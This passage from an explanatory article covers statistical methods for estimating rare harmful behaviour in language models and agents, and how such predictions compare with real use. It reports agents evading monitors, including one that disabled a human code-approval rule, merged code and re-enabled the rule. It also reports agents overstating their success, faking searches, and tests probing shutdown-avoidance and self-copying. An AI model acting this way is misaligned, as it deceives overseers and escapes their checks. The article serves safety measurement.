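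The Alignment Research Center has described flaws in its own approach, one version of which models the activations of each layer from those of the layer before. In one example, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that can't model the function treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they match. Accurate estimates are also computationally infeasible for arbitrary programs. The researchers hope that estimates can be good enough to detect deliberate harm if they draw on the same information that shaped the model during training.

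### Progress on untrained networks

In May 2026, the Center reported a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than by sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with random weights and random inputs. These networks lack the attention mechanism of language models. The researchers calculate the approximate distribution of activations at each layer without running any input through the network. They start from a bell curve and track the averages, correlations and a few higher-order departures from that shape.

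In one test, the method estimated how often a value in a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it had a relative error under 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000. Naive sampling would need about six million samples to match that accuracy. The method remained better than the alternatives for events as rare as about 1 in 57 million.

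This answers Matolcsi's complaint that the Center's methods had performed worse than simpler ones, but not his doubt about long responses. The calculation becomes less accurate with depth, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. It also relies on the weights being random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the higher-order departures it omits can matter much more in a trained network.

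The Alignment Research Center has since offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls the same task for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director writes that researchers still can't predict, by analysing how GPT-5.6 works, how often it solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, so they have to run it and count. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

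## What does a measured rate say about deployment?

Most experiments with splitting and importance sampling measure how often a model does harm after one fixed prompt. In deployment, users send millions of different prompts, and an agent also meets different files, websites and databases. Let d(x) be the share of deployment runs that start from situation x (a prompt together with its environment), and p(x) the rate of harm in that situation. The overall rate is

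R = Σ d(x) · p(x)

Suppose one situation in 10,000 leads to harm 10% of the time, and every other situation leads to harm once in a million runs. The overall rate is then

0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000, and the dangerous situations account for 91% of it. A tester who picks 100 situations at random and measures each rate exactly has a 99% chance of picking none of the dangerous ones. She will then report a rate of 1 in a million, eleven times too low, and nothing in her data will suggest that it's wrong. For a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous situation, she needs about 30,000.

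If she runs each situation several times, the earlier variance formula for branching applies, with situations in place of prefixes. With a budget of 10 million runs, running 1,000 situations 10,000 times each gives a relative error of about 290%, while running 10 million situations once each gives 9.5%. Repeating each prompt helps her learn which prompts are dangerous but is a poor way to measure the overall rate.

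The Weighted Ensemble method could in principle measure the overall rate too. The tester would start it from N prompts drawn at random from real use, each with weight 1/N, and the proof of unbiasedness would still hold. But the method can't copy a prompt that isn't in the sample. With 14,336 starting prompts, there would be a 24% chance that none was dangerous.

Angell and colleagues reworded requests and found that real prompts do differ this much. They conclude that the estimate for a single prompt is "a poor proxy for deployment behavior".

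### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

A developer can't test every prompt that users will send, but she may be able to predict how bad the worst ones will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring p(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for a sample of prompts and studying its highest values. Let Q(n) be the rate that only one prompt in n reaches. They assume that, for large n,

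−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

and find the constants C and k by fitting a line to the ten highest rates in the sample. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose one sampled prompt in 100 has a rate of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when n grew tenfold, and in the forecast it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. So one prompt in 10,000 should have a rate of at least 0.2% (10^−2.67), and one in 100,000 should have a rate of at least 1.7% (10^−1.78).

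Jones and colleagues use this curve to forecast the highest rate among n prompts, the share of prompts whose rate exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This last figure can be close to 100% even if no single prompt is very dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a rate of 1 in 20,000, it is 99.3%.

They tested the forecasts on single responses from Claude models. For misuse, another model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts and had the model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast for deployments at most about a thousand times larger. The table gives the average error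 in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the sampled rates (after taking logarithms twice) instead of only the highest ones.

| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest rate among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
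| Misaligned actions: highest rate, when no sampled prompt exceeded 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest rate in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline, so it more often errs towards overestimating, which is the cautious direction.

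Most of the misuse forecasts concern the probability of one exact sentence, such as a statement that bleach and vinegar make chlorine gas, or of a keyword in that sentence. A model can calculate these probabilities in one pass, but it could give the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 responses per request and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. If fewer than ten requests about a substance produced any hits, they drew 500 responses per request instead. They included only substances for which the highest rate among 100 requests was below 50%. The forecasts of the highest rate had an average error of only 0.17.

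The forecast also assumes that the highest rates rise smoothly as the sample grows. In the example at the start of this section, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing only prompts with a rate of 1 in a million. A curve fitted to such a sample would be flat, and the forecast would miss the 10% rates that appear among 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to show how the extremes behave. They drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change what they ask.

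Later research has mainly improved the inputs to such forecasts. Angell and colleagues replaced the exact sentences and keywords with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful response. They report that these estimates accurately predict average and worst-case harm on prompts outside the sample. Parulekar and Liu also suggest using their estimates of rare events as inputs, although their experiments measure a model's next token on random input.

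### A rate for an artificial set of prompts

Another approach is to define a set of prompts mathematically and measure the rate over that set. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* does this for single responses, using subset simulation.

1. Draw 200 random numbers from a bell curve.
2. Convert them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, the space in which that model represents each token as a list of numbers.
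3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and send the resulting text to the target model.
4. After 1,000 prompts, keep the tenth with the most severe responses.
5. Make small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts to get 900 new ones, rejecting any change whose response falls below the current level of severity.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.

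As in adaptive splitting, the estimate is the product of the fractions of prompts that passed each level. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts reach the target, the researchers stop and report that share as the estimate. The method needs only the target model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

The table shows how often six models wrote at least 20,000 tokens. Each model's own embeddings defined the prompts in the middle column, and Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings defined them in the last column.

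| Target model | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |

Nemotron's rate changes by a factor of almost 60 depending on which model supplied the prompts. Both figures are correct because they are rates over different sets of prompts. The last column allows a fair comparison between models, but the researchers warn that the probabilities are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". Few users type prompts made of 40 randomly chosen tokens, and the safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of these prompts.

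To check accuracy, the researchers ran the method five times in each of four configurations and compared it with ordinary sampling. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. The rarest reported rate, about 1 in 4,300 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing at least 6,000 tokens, was not checked this way, and the researchers claim accuracy only for the range they checked. The experiments also measure length and repetition, which software can count exactly, while most harms have to be identified by a judge that makes mistakes.

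### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts. The judge detects 90% of harmful rollouts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). In 10 million rollouts, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Rollouts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,090 |

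Only 0.9% of the flagged rollouts are harmful, and the measured rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. For half of the flagged rollouts to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in a million.

Writing f for the share of rollouts flagged, s for the sensitivity and a for the false-alarm rate, the true rate is

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

In this example, f is 0.001009. If the tester knows a exactly, the formula gives the right answer. If she believes that a is 0.00099 instead of 0.001, which is 1% too low, her estimate is twice the true rate. If her value for a is 1% too high, her estimate is negative. To measure a to within 1%, she would need about 10,000 false alarms, and therefore 10 million rollouts that she already knows to be harmless.

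Branching doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags a rollout. If 1,000 retained hits represent the flagged rollouts correctly, about nine of them are harmful. Among the raw, unweighted hits, the harmful share can be even smaller. For example, the disk-tidying agent might sometimes write a guide that quotes a delete command, and the judge might wrongly flag the quotation as an attempt to run the command. The judge's score rises as the agent writes the guide, so the tester copies these prefixes many times. A real deletion may happen without any earlier rise in the score, from a prefix that she never copied. Her hits would then include hundreds of low-weight false alarms and perhaps one or two high-weight real deletions.

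A trained proposal can also learn to trigger false alarms from the judge, since its training rewards anything the judge flags. If false alarms are a hundred times as common as real harm, they will make up most of its early training examples.

The tester can correct the measured rate by having a person read a sample of the flagged rollouts, each chosen with probability proportional to its weight. She then multiplies the share the reader confirms by the total weight of the flagged rollouts, and divides by the judge's sensitivity. In the example, the total weight is 0.001009 and the confirmed share is about 0.89%, which gives 0.000009. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

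At that share of genuine hits, estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 confirmed hits, which means a person must read about 11,000 flagged rollouts. A second judge with the same error rates can reduce this work if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Of the 10,090 rollouts the first judge flagged, the second would flag 81 harmful ones and about ten harmless ones, so a person would need to read only about 110 for each 100 confirmed hits. But judges built from similar models may make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, about 5,000 remain, and only 1.6% of the rollouts flagged by both are harmful.

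Reading the flagged rollouts can't reveal harm the judge missed. In the example, the judge misses ten harmful rollouts among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of the unflagged rollouts would almost certainly contain none of them. The tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity on harmful rollouts she found in other ways, and that sensitivity may differ for kinds of harm she has never seen.

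### Checking predictions against real use

Companies that run models can compare their predictions with what the models later do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. A language-model judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, they ran the same judge on the new model's real conversations.

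Over three releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

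Outside testers have no access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that supplied the prompts for PosteriorBench. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final response to these conversations. For 95% of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' tasks, such as misreporting completed work, than for the rest. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly short.

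Sheahan and Carroll describe the test as reaching rates as low as 0.001%, but that is a single hit in 100,000 responses. One hit is compatible with rates from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. The production rates came from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. At a rate of 0.001%, 200,000 conversations would contain two hits on average. The comparison can test predictions of common misbehaviour, but it provides little evidence about rates near 1 in 100,000.

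Agreement between the two rates also doesn't show that the judge is right. If a behaviour never occurs but the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 in both settings, both measured rates will be about 1 in 10,000 and the prediction will look accurate.

Records of agents at work are scarcer. *SWE-chat* is a public dataset of 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, with more than 63,000 prompts and 355,000 tool calls. In 2026, researchers judged 8,600 real sessions from this dataset and their own use of coding agents. They found severe "monitor evasion", where the agent weakened or avoided a check on its own work, in 1.9% of sessions. They found that the agent severely overstated its success in 1.8%. In one case, an agent switched off the rule that required another person to approve its code, merged the code and switched the rule back on.

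A second model generated arguments against every severe rating from the first judge, and people reviewed disagreements while refining the judge's instructions. False alarms matter much less at a rate near 2%, because a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would account for only about one flagged session in twenty.

Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more checks to evade than in most sessions. A company whose projects all have such rules could see a much higher rate than 1.9%, while a hobbyist with no such rules would see no monitor evasion.

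The rate also depends on the unit. Sessions in SWE-chat average about 59 tool calls. If each severe session contained one act of evasion, a rate of 1.9% per session would be about 1 in 3,100 per tool call. Comparing an agent's rate per session with a chat model's rate per response means comparing very different amounts of activity.

The table shows the lowest rate of a behaviour that each dataset can validate. With 100 expected hits, sampling error is about 10%. The last column is calculated in the same way as the upper limit on the rate when a test finds no hits.

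| Data | Number | Rate that gives 100 expected hits | Rate with a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations, Williams and colleagues, all releases together | 1.3 million | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 430,000 |
| WildChat responses per model, Sheahan and Carroll | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Coding-agent sessions | 8,600 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 2,900 |

A harm that agents do once in 100,000 sessions would have had about an 8% chance of appearing in the 8,600 sessions. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the resulting bias, which is the idea behind importance sampling and splitting. Researchers could use data from real use to check such a method on behaviours that occur once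 in 1,000 or 10,000 responses, but its estimates for rarer behaviours would remain unchecked.

### How tests differ from deployment

Williams and colleagues traced the errors in their GPT-5.4 predictions to differences between the old and new conversations, and between the software that generated the test responses and the software that served real users. The software difference caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production software, the worst error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

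For agents, the tools are harder to copy. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tool results in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. With basic imitation alone, another model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This is encouraging, but an imitation can look realistic in nearly every session and still leave out the rare tool failure that leads to harm. A simulated user raises the same concern.

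A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. In the simulated deployment, that share and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their production levels. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour. But if an agent did harm only when it believed the situation was real, and it recognised 99% of tests, the measured rate would be a hundredth of the real one, however many rollouts the tester used.

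The way people use a model also changes after release. In the opening example, if the dangerous situations became three times as common, the overall rate would rise from 1.1 to 3.1 in 100,000 without any change in the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. People who want the model to do harm will look for prompts that work and reuse them, which can't be predicted from a sample of last month's conversations.

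### Severity

A rate counts every hit equally. Two agents may each delete the wrong files once in 100,000 runs, but one deletes temporary files and the other deletes customer records. To compare them, a tester can give each hit a cost c and estimate the expected cost per run by adding up the products of weight and cost:

expected cost = Σ wᵢcᵢ

This estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the estimated rate, but it can be much noisier. Suppose 999 in 1,000 harmful rollouts cost $100 each, and the other costs $10 million. The average cost of a harmful rollout is about $10,100, and the $10 million disaster accounts for 99% of it. A tester who finds 100 independent, equally weighted harmful rollouts has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. She would then estimate the average cost at $100, even though her estimate of the rate might be accurate to within 10%.

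She could treat the disaster as a separate harmful event and add levels to the splitting procedure until it appears. If the overall rate of harm is 1 in 100,000, the rate of disasters is 1 in 100 million, and no set of real sessions described here is large enough to check that rate.

The harm may be hard to judge. In the study of the 8,600 coding sessions, a case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, and the transcript had to contain evidence of this. Without the full codebase, the researchers could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Skipping the same test may do no damage in one project and let a serious security flaw through in another, and the two transcripts could be almost identical.
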